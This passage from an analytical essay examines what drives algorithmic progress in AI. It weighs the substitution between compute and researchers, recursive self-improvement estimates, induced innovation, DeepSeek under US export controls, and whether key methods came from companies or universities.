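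In the second specification, Whitfill and Wu set K at a third of C throughout, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but much of that fit is automatic. The assumed ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would make K nine times C. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not change, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio shifted over time.

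The first specification assumes that the compute needed for a useful experiment does not grow with C, and the second that it grows in proportion to C. Peter Barnett's review of published innovations suggests something in between. The compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year while frontier training runs grew fivefold, so it grew roughly as C^0.57. Josephson's claim that the most valuable advances take the most compute to validate would support the second specification, but the Transformer needed only modest experiments, which is evidence against that claim.

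### Objections to the estimates

One reader of the online version calculated that the dataset gave OpenAI about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOPs of research compute for 2023 and 2024, worth about $30 million, even though the company had spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. The authors replied that undercounting does not bias σ if the missing fraction is unrelated to wages and compute prices, but they agreed that the gap should make everyone less certain.

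Another reader doubted that laboratories minimise costs as the method requires. He guessed that Anthropic would gain much more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, yet it spends far more on chips. By his figures, spending and usefulness were mismatched by a factor of nine. Whitfill replied that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would cut the mismatch to less than a factor of four. But he accepted that bulk discounts on chips and the difficulty of hiring quickly could bias the result. He also agreed that σ may change over time, so progress might accelerate for a while and then stall.

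A third objection is that the model treats all researchers as alike. Companies cannot hire many people who think ten times faster, so we can learn little from their spending about how well faster or cleverer AI researchers could make do with less compute. The authors accepted this objection too.

### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. Besides the usual measurement problems, they typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the short run. Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that suit whatever they have in abundance, and estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, are closer to 1. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. But extrapolating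 far beyond the data is just as unreliable when it supports Davidson's view, and AI systems could reorganise research quickly only if methods that need less compute exist.

He expects large gains from better researchers as well as from more of them. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. This is weak evidence, since it consists of eight guesses about a situation nobody has observed. In the CES formula, better labour raises L but doesn't change the ceiling.

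A more serious challenge is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of performance, so both inputs grow and the ceiling disappears. Whitfill and Wu agreed when a reader raised this, and accepted that their first estimate would then be wrong because it understated how much cheaper compute had become. They noted that the argument fails for frontier-sized experiments, because better methods improve the trial runs and the frontier run equally. A laboratory could avoid this problem, at least for a while, by holding its models' performance fixed and using less and less compute to reach it.

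In reply to the point about frontier experiments, Davidson argues that training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. A commenter objected that an individual laboratory need not have cut back. A laboratory that moves from $1 million models to $100 million models can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run. Davidson thought, without much confidence, that laboratories had enlarged their training runs faster than their stock of chips. The history is also weaker evidence than it looks, because measured progress could have held steady while discovery slowed if larger runs raised the savings from old innovations.

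Davidson considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because an unlimited number of researchers could do so much to shrink experiments and improve every part of the system. He formed this judgement partly in conversation with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

His last argument is that laboratories need only one route around the bottleneck. They might extrapolate from small runs, have models generate better data, or improve the software that lets a finished model use tools. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty give a reason for caution in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). AI agents can try out new prompts and tools at little expense, but they have a harder time improving initial training because learning whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. The routes that are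 inexpensive to test may therefore run out first.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If effective compute tripled each year, that rise would take more than ten years. A ceiling of 5.7 would rule out Davidson's scenario, and so would the ceiling of 7.6 that follows from ρ = −0.2 if compute's share is two-thirds. He thinks the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, but in the table above the results for the two values already differ threefold at a thousand times today's labour.

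### A newer calibration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, led by Cunningham with Whitfill and Wu among its nine authors, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings on substitution inconclusive. It examines how much a more capable AI system raises research effort overall, including the effect of any bottleneck, and offers no new estimate of σ.

The paper measures capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and that multiplying effective compute by *e* (about 2.72) adds 6.5 points. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates without additional people or chips if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude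 makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold.

The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers may still have to wait for trial runs. But 9% is an average, and the recent return would be about 15% if the whole gain had come over the last nine points. In a note for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose. They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

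*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a direct test of AI labour on the NanoGPT speedrun. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and their spending covered chips as well as thinking, so the plateau may reflect a shortage of good ideas rather than of compute.

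### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment in 2025, including one to isolate the contribution of data and another to test how well methods found in small runs work in large ones. Patel and Han have since done the first at small scale. The studies of LSTMs, mixture-of-experts models and optimisers do part of the second, but only a company that can afford a frontier run can test the methods at that scale.

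The third would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. No such trial appears to have been published. In September 2026 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed a version that randomises both labour and compute among the evidence that would be useful for laboratories to produce, and noted that it would be expensive. It suggests using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

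*TasteVal* (2026), which is similar to the proposed trial, compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts. An AI researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them on one H100. The budget is 40 hours of chip time, which at full speed is about 1.4×10²⁰ FLOPs, more than the original Transformer experiments used. Because the budget is fixed, the test cannot show how discovery depends on compute, but researchers could repeat it with larger and smaller budgets.

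The survey of managers would probably not settle the dispute. With s = 0.5, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, 1.40-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4, and no manager could tell these apart. A survey could detect the extreme case in which more staff achieve nothing without more experiments. A trial would have to change labour much more to distinguish between the values that Davidson and his critics disagree about. With a hundred times the labour, research effort rises 10-fold, 6.0-fold and 3.9-fold for the same three values of ρ, but a laboratory could supply that much labour only with AI agents.

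## How growing compute budgets steer what researchers work on

Compute may affect what researchers look for as well as how much they find. A laboratory that expects to train much larger models next year has reason to work on ideas that help large models most. If many laboratories do this, measured progress will depend heavily on scale, even if ideas that help models of every size equally are just as common.

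The economist John Hicks described this kind of response, now known as induced innovation, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. John Habakkuk, an economic historian, used similar reasoning in 1962 to explain American industrialisation. Land was plentiful and labour scarce, so employers wanted labour-saving machines. Critics replied that he had left out high interest rates, which should have discouraged spending on machines.

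Computation has become much cheaper relative to AI researchers' time. By Hicks's reasoning, this should lead researchers to favour methods that replace human work with computation, such as training on raw text instead of human-labelled examples.

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, described two opposing effects on invention. The price effect encourages inventions that make a scarce input more productive, because scarce inputs are expensive, while the market-size effect encourages inventions that make a plentiful input more productive, because there is more of it to improve. The market-size effect is stronger if the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is above 1, and the price effect is stronger if it is below 1. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this elasticity for compute and research labour is above 1 and the other is below, so the theory gives no clear prediction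 for AI research as a whole.

Larger training runs raise the value of saving compute, while falling FLOP prices reduce it. If a dollar buys 30% more FLOPs each year and the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold, the cost of a frontier run rises about 3.8-fold a year (5/1.3). Halving the compute for such a run then saves about 3.8 times as much money as it would have a year earlier. The growth of training runs has therefore outweighed the falling price of a FLOP, giving laboratories more and more reason to look for savings of every kind.

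### A choice between two ideas

Suppose a research team has time to develop only one of two ideas. Idea P doubles efficiency at any scale. Idea Q has a compute-equivalent gain of

(C/10¹⁸)^0.2

where C is training compute.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain from P | Gain from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3.2×10¹⁹ | 2 | 2 |
| 10²² | 2 | 6.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 2 | 25 |

A team that will only ever train at 10¹⁹ FLOPs should choose P, but one that trains at 10²⁵ should choose Q, which gives it an effective compute of 2.5×10²⁶ FLOPs instead of 2×10²⁵. The choice also depends on how fast a team expects its training runs to grow. If a team trains at 10¹⁹ FLOPs today and its runs grow fivefold a year, Q overtakes P in about nine months, so it should already choose Q if it is planning a year ahead.

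At that rate, the laboratory's runs would reach 10²⁵ FLOPs in about 8.6 years. Over that period, Q alone would raise the laboratory's measured efficiency 1.38-fold a year, with no further discoveries. An analyst looking back would find that all the progress came from a scale-dependent innovation, and might conclude that scale-invariant ideas are rare, even though P was available the whole time and nobody developed it. The 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes may partly reflect choices like developing Q instead of P.

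The same record could arise without foresight. Even if researchers explored ideas at random, developers of large models would keep Q and drop P whenever they could not use both. That would be selection after discovery, whereas induced innovation changes what researchers search for. The example also exaggerates the conflict between P and Q, because a laboratory with enough staff could develop both. If the gains multiplied, the combined gain would be 50-fold at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

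### Research that makes larger runs possible

Growing budgets also create demand for research that makes larger training runs workable, even when it saves no FLOPs. Patel and Han, who attributed more of the gain in their experiment to newer data than to newer model recipes, think this is the main value of work on models. Training breaks down in new ways as models, passages and clusters of chips grow. The error signals used to adjust the parameters can explode or shrink to almost nothing as they pass back through many layers. Chips run out of memory or wait for data from other chips. Researchers have responded with better starting values for the parameters, better-placed normalisation, mixture-of-experts designs and faster code such as FlashAttention.

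Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of research that makes larger training runs possible. For example, an old method might fail in every run above 10²² FLOPs, and a new form of normalisation might fix this without saving compute in smaller runs. The gain from normalisation is then exactly 1 up to 10²² FLOPs and undefined above that, because no amount of compute lets the old method match the new one. The same happens when an old method levels off. If a laboratory then trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOPs, the usual accounting attributes the whole improvement to a hundredfold increase in compute and none of it to research. In practice, engineers can often keep an old method going with smaller adjustments or repeated restarts, in which case the gain would be finite and would grow with scale.

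Patel and Han could not test this argument because their runs were too small. They suspect that the extra normalisation in OLMo 2 and a layer design in GPT-NeoX matter more in larger models. If so, their 3.7-fold gain for newer recipes understates what research on models contributed. But laboratories needed much of that research only because their budgets were growing. A laboratory that stayed at 10²¹ FLOPs would not have needed the fix in the example.

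### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

Chip design can also influence which ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker gives examples from early computer science in which this delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures. She adds that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to depart from established methods.

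The Transformer probably benefited from being well suited to chips built for parallel calculation, because unlike an LSTM, it can process a whole training passage at once. Comparisons in FLOPs leave out this advantage, so developers had a reason to choose the Transformer beyond its compute-equivalent gain. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

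Researchers also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that new algorithms can create a market for new kinds of chips. The fact that popular methods suit popular chips therefore does not show which came first.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument about growing compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He reviewed decades of work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem helped at first but then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation eventually beat them.

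Sutton argued that most researchers worked as if their compute would stay constant. If he is right, growing compute influenced which ideas survived much more than what researchers chose to study. Laboratories that plan their runs with scaling laws may respond faster to growing compute, but the history he describes is a reason not to assume they do.

### DeepSeek under export controls

If plentiful compute draws researchers towards ideas that need large runs, scarce compute should push them to use it more efficiently. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Many commentators think DeepSeek's success shows that the restrictions backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, for example, says that "scarcity fosters innovation".

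DeepSeek's engineers describe designing around the limits that US export controls placed on their chips. They trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip that complied with the early rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links between the chips in each server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. During training, the team therefore avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations among several chips and needs constant traffic between them. The network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but policy and regulatory constraints limited it to just over 2,000.

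The export controls explain other parts of the design less well. DeepSeek-V3 spreads 256 experts over eight servers and sends each token to eight experts. If those eight were all on different servers, the network would have to carry eight copies of the token. The router therefore picks experts on at most four servers, which halves the maximum traffic, and the faster links inside each server pass the token on. This limit would be at least as useful with H100s, although Zhao and colleagues present it as an adaptation to the H800. The bottleneck is the network between servers, which is about a quarter as fast as the links inside an H800 server and would be about a ninth as fast as the links inside an H100 server.

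The controls alone also don't easily explain DeepSeek's compressed record of earlier text. Alibaba faced the same controls, but its Qwen2.5 72B needs 327 kilobytes per token for this record, compared with 70 for DeepSeek's model and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Zhao and colleagues also describe a memory shortage that affects every developer. They estimate that models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory typically grows by less than 50%.

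Chip scarcity did not turn DeepSeek away from ideas that depend on scale. The largest compute saving in DeepSeek-V3 comes from its mixture-of-experts design, and the gain from this design grows with compute. Training takes about 250 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design as a finer-grained version of earlier ones such as GShard, which came from Google, a company with plenty of chips. The French company Mistral, which US chip export controls did not affect, also released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023.

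Other Chinese companies have worked on efficiency too. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* mentions Moonshot's cheaper form of attention, which handles passages of up to a million tokens, and Alibaba's use of 4-bit numbers. The pattern is real, but several causes other than the controls could produce it:

- **Less money.** Zhao and colleagues write that giant clusters cost too much for smaller companies, and they name Mistral alongside DeepSeek as a company trying to compete anyway.
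- **A position behind the frontier.** Because of algorithmic progress, which James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security points to in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, a company that follows others will look thrifty however many chips it has.
- **Borrowed ideas.** Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* reports that Chinese AI inventors cite frontier US research far more than US inventors cite Chinese research.

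### Studies of redirected research

The most direct test so far compares the topics of Chinese and American papers. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to scarce compute, including model compression, memory savings and cheaper training. For each topic they calculated

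(China − US in a given quarter) − (China − US in the third quarter of 2022)

where each term counts authors' contributions to papers. The difference rose after the October 2022 controls, which they interpret as a shift in China's research emphasis.

The measured gap between China and the US in compression work can grow even if neither country changes its emphasis, because the measure uses counts instead of shares. If both countries devote 5% of their output to compression, and China's total grows from 20,000 contributions to 40,000 while the US total grows from 16,000 to 20,000, the gap grows from 200 to 1,000. China's AI output has grown sharply relative to the US's. The data also include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether the trend had already begun.

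Jin and colleagues also examined forks, which are copies of software projects that developers make on GitHub. Around four US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the series they attribute to China and by 0.012 in the American series. They assigned forks to countries by the hour of day, counting every fork up to the 17th hour as Chinese. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese series includes Europe's working day and part of the American morning. Forks also measure software use, which is at best indirect evidence of what researchers study.

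A much better designed study examines an earlier policy, the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drawn up a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms increased research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%.

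This is good evidence that controls can increase innovation, but weaker evidence that they change its direction. The affected firms' patents related to the restricted products rose by 65% and their other patents by 42%, so most of the response was an overall increase in research. Their Chinese suppliers did change direction, more than quadrupling their patents related to the restricted goods with no significant rise in their other patents. However, officials chose the dropped products partly for their lower military value, so the products were not a random sample. Firms that need machine parts may also respond differently from laboratories that need chips.

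*The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to US tariffs filed fewer patents, and that these patents became less similar to recent American ones. This fits Acemoglu's market-size effect, because tariffs shrink the market for inventions aimed at American buyers.

The conference summary *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition* reports that benchmark performance rose after successive restrictions on Nvidia chips. Performance was rising anyway, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of what caused the rise.

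### Separating induced direction from coincidence

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 export controls. Demand for cheaper language models then grew everywhere, so efficiency research in China would likely have grown with or without a chip shortage. A convincing study would measure each topic's share of Chinese research, starting several years before 2022, and compare Chinese groups that depended on the restricted chips with groups that did not. Measuring that dependence would be difficult because the controls do not stop Chinese users from renting chips in other countries, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes.

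The details of the US export controls allow a sharper test of whether scarcity steers research. The H800 had slower links between chips than the H100 but the same speed in ordinary training calculations. After the October 2023 rules blocked it, Nvidia offered China the H20, which has far less computing speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. If scarcity does steer research, Chinese work should have shifted from reducing communication between chips to reducing FLOPs, and American work should not have. A general trend towards efficiency would not produce that shift.

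Loosening the export controls could test the effect in reverse. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* reports that in January 2026 the United States began reviewing case by case the sale of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, and capped total sales to China at half the equivalent US volume. If more chips arrive, interest in saving compute should fade, though perhaps slowly, because companies have made commitments in the meantime. *Where Are They Now*, a newsletter article, reports that DeepSeek worked with Huawei before V4's launch to make the model run on Chinese chips.

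The best evidence on whether growing compute budgets change what researchers work on would be laboratories' own records of which ideas they considered, tested and adopted. If budgets do have this effect, teams should start testing more scale-dependent ideas once they learn that larger runs are coming, before those runs begin. If budgets only affect which finished ideas are adopted, teams should keep testing the same mix of ideas and change only which ones they adopt. An experiment could check this by giving every team the same compute for trials, telling half of them that the final run will use 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the other half that it will use 10²², and comparing how the gains from their proposals change with scale.

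## Whether innovations come from compute-rich labs or from academia

Labs keep most of their research records private, but anyone can look up who wrote the papers behind an open model's methods. If computing power drives discovery, most of those methods should come from the companies with the most chips. If discovery depends mainly on people and ideas, universities and small groups should keep contributing roughly in proportion to their number of researchers.

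This test is imperfect because rich companies have more skilled researchers as well as more chips, so a method from Google could be the result of either. Methods from people with few chips are easier to interpret, since each one shows that somebody could find it without much compute.

### Twelve components of open models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent open model whose developers trained most of its parts with Muon and the rest with AdamW. The table traces these optimisers and ten other common components to their first papers, though few models use all twelve. Four of them need a short explanation:

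- RMSNorm is a simplified form of normalisation.
- SwiGLU is an activation function.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of learning from human feedback that does without the second model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question.

The FLOP counts are Barnett's estimates, and the gains come from studies discussed earlier.

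| Component | First paper | Authors' institutions | Resources | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | MIT, University of Toronto | No estimate | 2 or more, rising with scale |
| Adam | 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOPs for AdamW | 1.67 for AdamW over SGD |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Microsoft | Two graphics cards for tests on tiny images | None |
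| Transformer | 2017 | Google | 4×10¹⁹ FLOPs | 352 over the LSTM at the 2023 frontier |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | 1.4×10²⁰ FLOPs | About 2 for newer normalisation |
| Corpus filtering | No clear first paper; CCNet (2019) is an early one | Facebook | 2.8×10²¹ FLOPs | About 2.2 for a later filter |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | Google | 5.6×10²⁰ FLOPs | No separate figure |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology | 9.6×10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1.44 |
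| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo | 6.2×10²⁰ FLOPs | None in FLOPs, but saves time |
| DPO | 2023 | Stanford | No estimate | None |
| GRPO | 2024 | DeepSeek, with Tsinghua and Peking Universities | No estimate | None |
| Muon | 2024 | Informal group of seven people | Eight H100s for speedrun tests | 1.1 to 1.4 over AdamW |

Six of the twelve innovations came from companies, five from universities and one from an informal group. The count would be seven from companies and four from universities if mixture-of-experts were dated to 2017, when Google researchers adapted the idea to large language models.

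Not all companies have a lot of compute. Zhuiyi, a Shenzhen firm that makes customer-service software, developed rotary encoding on hardware about as fast as a single H100. Only five of the twelve innovations came from companies with large clusters, namely Microsoft, Google (twice), Facebook and DeepSeek.

Companies' share is much larger when the innovations are weighted by gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which both came from Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. But the Transformer's inventors ran their experiments on one machine with eight chips, which many university departments could have afforded.

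Without the Transformer, whether universities or companies contributed more depends on who is credited with mixture-of-experts. If it is credited to universities, multiplying its gain by those for Adam and normalisation gives them about 6.7-fold, compared with about 3.2-fold for companies from rotary encoding and filtering. Crediting it to Google nearly reverses this, with 3.3-fold for universities and 6.3-fold for companies. These products are rough because the gains overlap and come from different experiments.

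### A longer list of innovations

Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 innovations on his list to companies and seven to universities. The universities' share has fallen, from four of the ten innovations before 2020 to three of the 26 since then.

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3. But leaving out those five raises the universities' share since 2020 only from 12% to 14%, so this bias explains little of the decline.

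Companies also used more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the median was about 10²² FLOPs for companies and 4×10²⁰ for universities. Part of this gap is because the company innovations are newer, and experiments of every kind have grown over time.

Many innovations classified as academic or industrial came from collaborations between the two. Barnett classifies *DataComp-LM*, the study of web filters, as academic, although some of its authors worked at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. He classifies a method for running models with 8-bit numbers as industrial, although its lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington.

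### The growth of the compute divide

Several studies have measured how far companies have pulled ahead of universities. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 *Science* paper from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared companies' and universities' hiring, publications, model sizes and results on 20 benchmarks.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models and looked separately at the quarter that used the most compute for their time. It also compared the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with company authors had hardware about five times as powerful as other teams', and about 30% of company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped university team.

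The newest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities' share of the most compute-intensive models | About 65% in the early 2010s | About 10% in the early 2020s | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Companies' share of the ten largest models | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 | Ahmed and colleagues |
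| Time for which companies, alone or with universities, led benchmarks | 62% before 2017 | 91% from 2020 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| North American AI PhD graduates joining companies | 21% in 2004 | Almost 70% in 2020 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Company papers among the year's 100 most cited | 19 in 2022 | 6 in 2024 | Stanford HAI |

Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in the Stanford survey for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. All three studies take their lists of models from versions of the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The database's criteria for a notable model have included wide use, which favours companies with many customers, though Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only on that basis.

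These figures show who trains large models, not who thinks of the methods. Companies would have produced nearly all the notable models of 2025 even if every idea in them had come from a university.

Publications are a better measure of research activity, and universities still produce most of them. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to universities and 11.5% to companies. Combined with Barnett's list, these shares imply that companies produced about 25 times as many adopted innovations per publication as universities did. The comparison is crude, since his list covers a decade and most AI papers have nothing to do with training language models. Even so, the number of papers is a poor guide to who produces the methods used in these models.

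Lack of compute may also influence which subjects university researchers choose. Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields. A 10% rise in such terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from university-only teams. In language modelling, the share fell by 2.76%. University researchers increasingly studied models that companies had already trained. The number of NeurIPS papers about Google's BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

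If university researchers avoid language-model training because they cannot afford it, they will find few improvements to it, however good their ideas are. Access to compute would then limit discovery by determining who works on the problem, even when a particular discovery requires little compute.

The trend of new AI PhDs choosing industry over academia may have reversed. According to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)*, an outside summary of the Stanford survey, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in universities instead of companies. That would slow universities' loss of talent but would not give them more chips.

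### Secrecy

Companies publish less than they discover, and the gap has probably widened. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from 94 NeurIPS papers on new models that about 81% of university teams and about 49% of company teams released their code. The sample is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. According to Stanford HAI, in 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. According to a commentary from Fudan University, average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

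Secrecy makes universities look more important than they are. Barnett's list, for example, leaves out methods that closed laboratories kept secret. A university group may also get credit for a method that a company was already using secretly. The fall in highly cited company papers from 19 to 6 is consistent with growing secrecy, although the ranking for recent years may still change as citations accumulate.

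### Researchers who move

An author's affiliation often doesn't fully show where an idea came from. Diederik Kingma, who co-wrote the Adam paper at the University of Amsterdam, later joined OpenAI. The GRPO paper's lead author did the work as an intern at DeepSeek while a doctoral student at Tsinghua. Companies get credit for ideas from people whom universities trained and sometimes still employ.

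Bibliographic databases can wrongly credit companies with university research. In *Who is leading in AI?*, a comparison of companies' research, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found that a database had assigned the AlexNet paper to OpenAI. AlexNet's inventors had worked at the University of Toronto, but a journal reprinted the paper in 2017, after one of them had moved to OpenAI. The three researchers removed that entry. They also credit Google with layer normalisation, the predecessor of RMSNorm, although two of its three authors were at Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, divided his time between Toronto and Google.

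### Adoption and credit

A method is more likely to become a landmark if a large laboratory uses it. Barnett, and separately Cottier and colleagues, selected innovations that the developers of well-known models had adopted or cited. Neither list can include a good university idea that no large laboratory tried, so the share of innovations from universities may be too low in both.

Often one group proposes an idea and another shows that it works at scale. Keller Jordan and six co-authors introduced the Muon optimizer in a web post in December 2024. Two months later, a team at the Chinese company Moonshot adapted it to larger models by adding weight decay and rescaling the updates. *DeepSeek-V4* credits both groups and uses both of Moonshot's changes. Jianlin Su, a member of the Moonshot team, had earlier invented rotary encoding at Zhuiyi.

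Identifying an innovation's origin is sometimes close to arbitrary. Pre-normalisation moves a Transformer's normalisation step earlier in each layer, which makes training more stable. Cottier and colleagues credit it to a 2019 Facebook paper because that paper contains the earliest use in a Transformer that they could find. Researchers at Nvidia instead cited GPT-2 and BERT. The GPT-2 paper cites earlier work on computer vision, which Cottier and colleagues treat as a separate innovation because it used a different kind of network.

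Proposing an idea usually takes less compute than proving it at scale, so counting the papers that first proposed each innovation favours the view that ideas matter most, whereas counting the papers that persuaded large laboratories would favour compute. For example, the Muon optimiser would be credited to an informal group under the first method and to Moonshot under the second.

### What the origins support

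Since 2020, researchers outside the laboratories with large clusters have produced rotary encoding, FlashAttention, DPO and Muon. These examples contradict a strict version of the compute view, in which only those laboratories can make important discoveries.

Universities publish about six times as many AI papers as companies but account for only a quarter as many innovations on Barnett's list, which suggests that more researchers don't automatically produce more progress. Progress seems to depend on having skilled people who work on the right problem and can run enough experiments.

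A few researchers may matter a great deal. Cottier and colleagues list 26 innovations that companies helped develop and that developers used in the ten largest well-documented language models of the time. Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher, wrote or co-wrote the papers behind nine of them, including the Transformer, SwiGLU and multi-query attention. Many of his colleagues had access to the same chips, so compute alone cannot explain his contribution.

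Compute still helped, because Shazeer found SwiGLU by testing variants. He could not explain why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Researchers without a theory to guide them depend on being able to run many experiments.

The universities' falling share since 2020 could mean that discovery now takes more compute, or that companies hired away the people most likely to make discoveries. Both changes happened over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to computing power, offer a way to test these explanations. If applicants who narrowly won an allocation went on to produce more widely adopted methods than applicants who narrowly missed one, the difference would probably come from compute. The trend also rests on few cases, since only three of the 26 innovations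 since 2020 came from universities. Reclassifying one paper would change their share from 12% to 8% or 15%.

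## What happens to progress when training compute stops growing

If the largest training runs stopped growing while research continued, it would be easier to see what causes algorithmic progress. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow only as fast as efficiency. Views about the causes of algorithmic progress differ on how fast efficiency would then improve.

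If research effort causes the gains, efficiency should keep tripling each year as long as laboratories keep adding researchers and experiment compute. If scale-dependent innovations cause much of them, progress should slow sharply. The exponent linking training compute to measured efficiency, κ, is 0.39 for the Transformer. At that value, larger training runs alone raised efficiency 1.9-fold a year, and efficiency would grow only 1.6-fold a year once runs stopped growing. If better data is the cause, little should change until laboratories run short of good text, practice tasks or the money to buy them.

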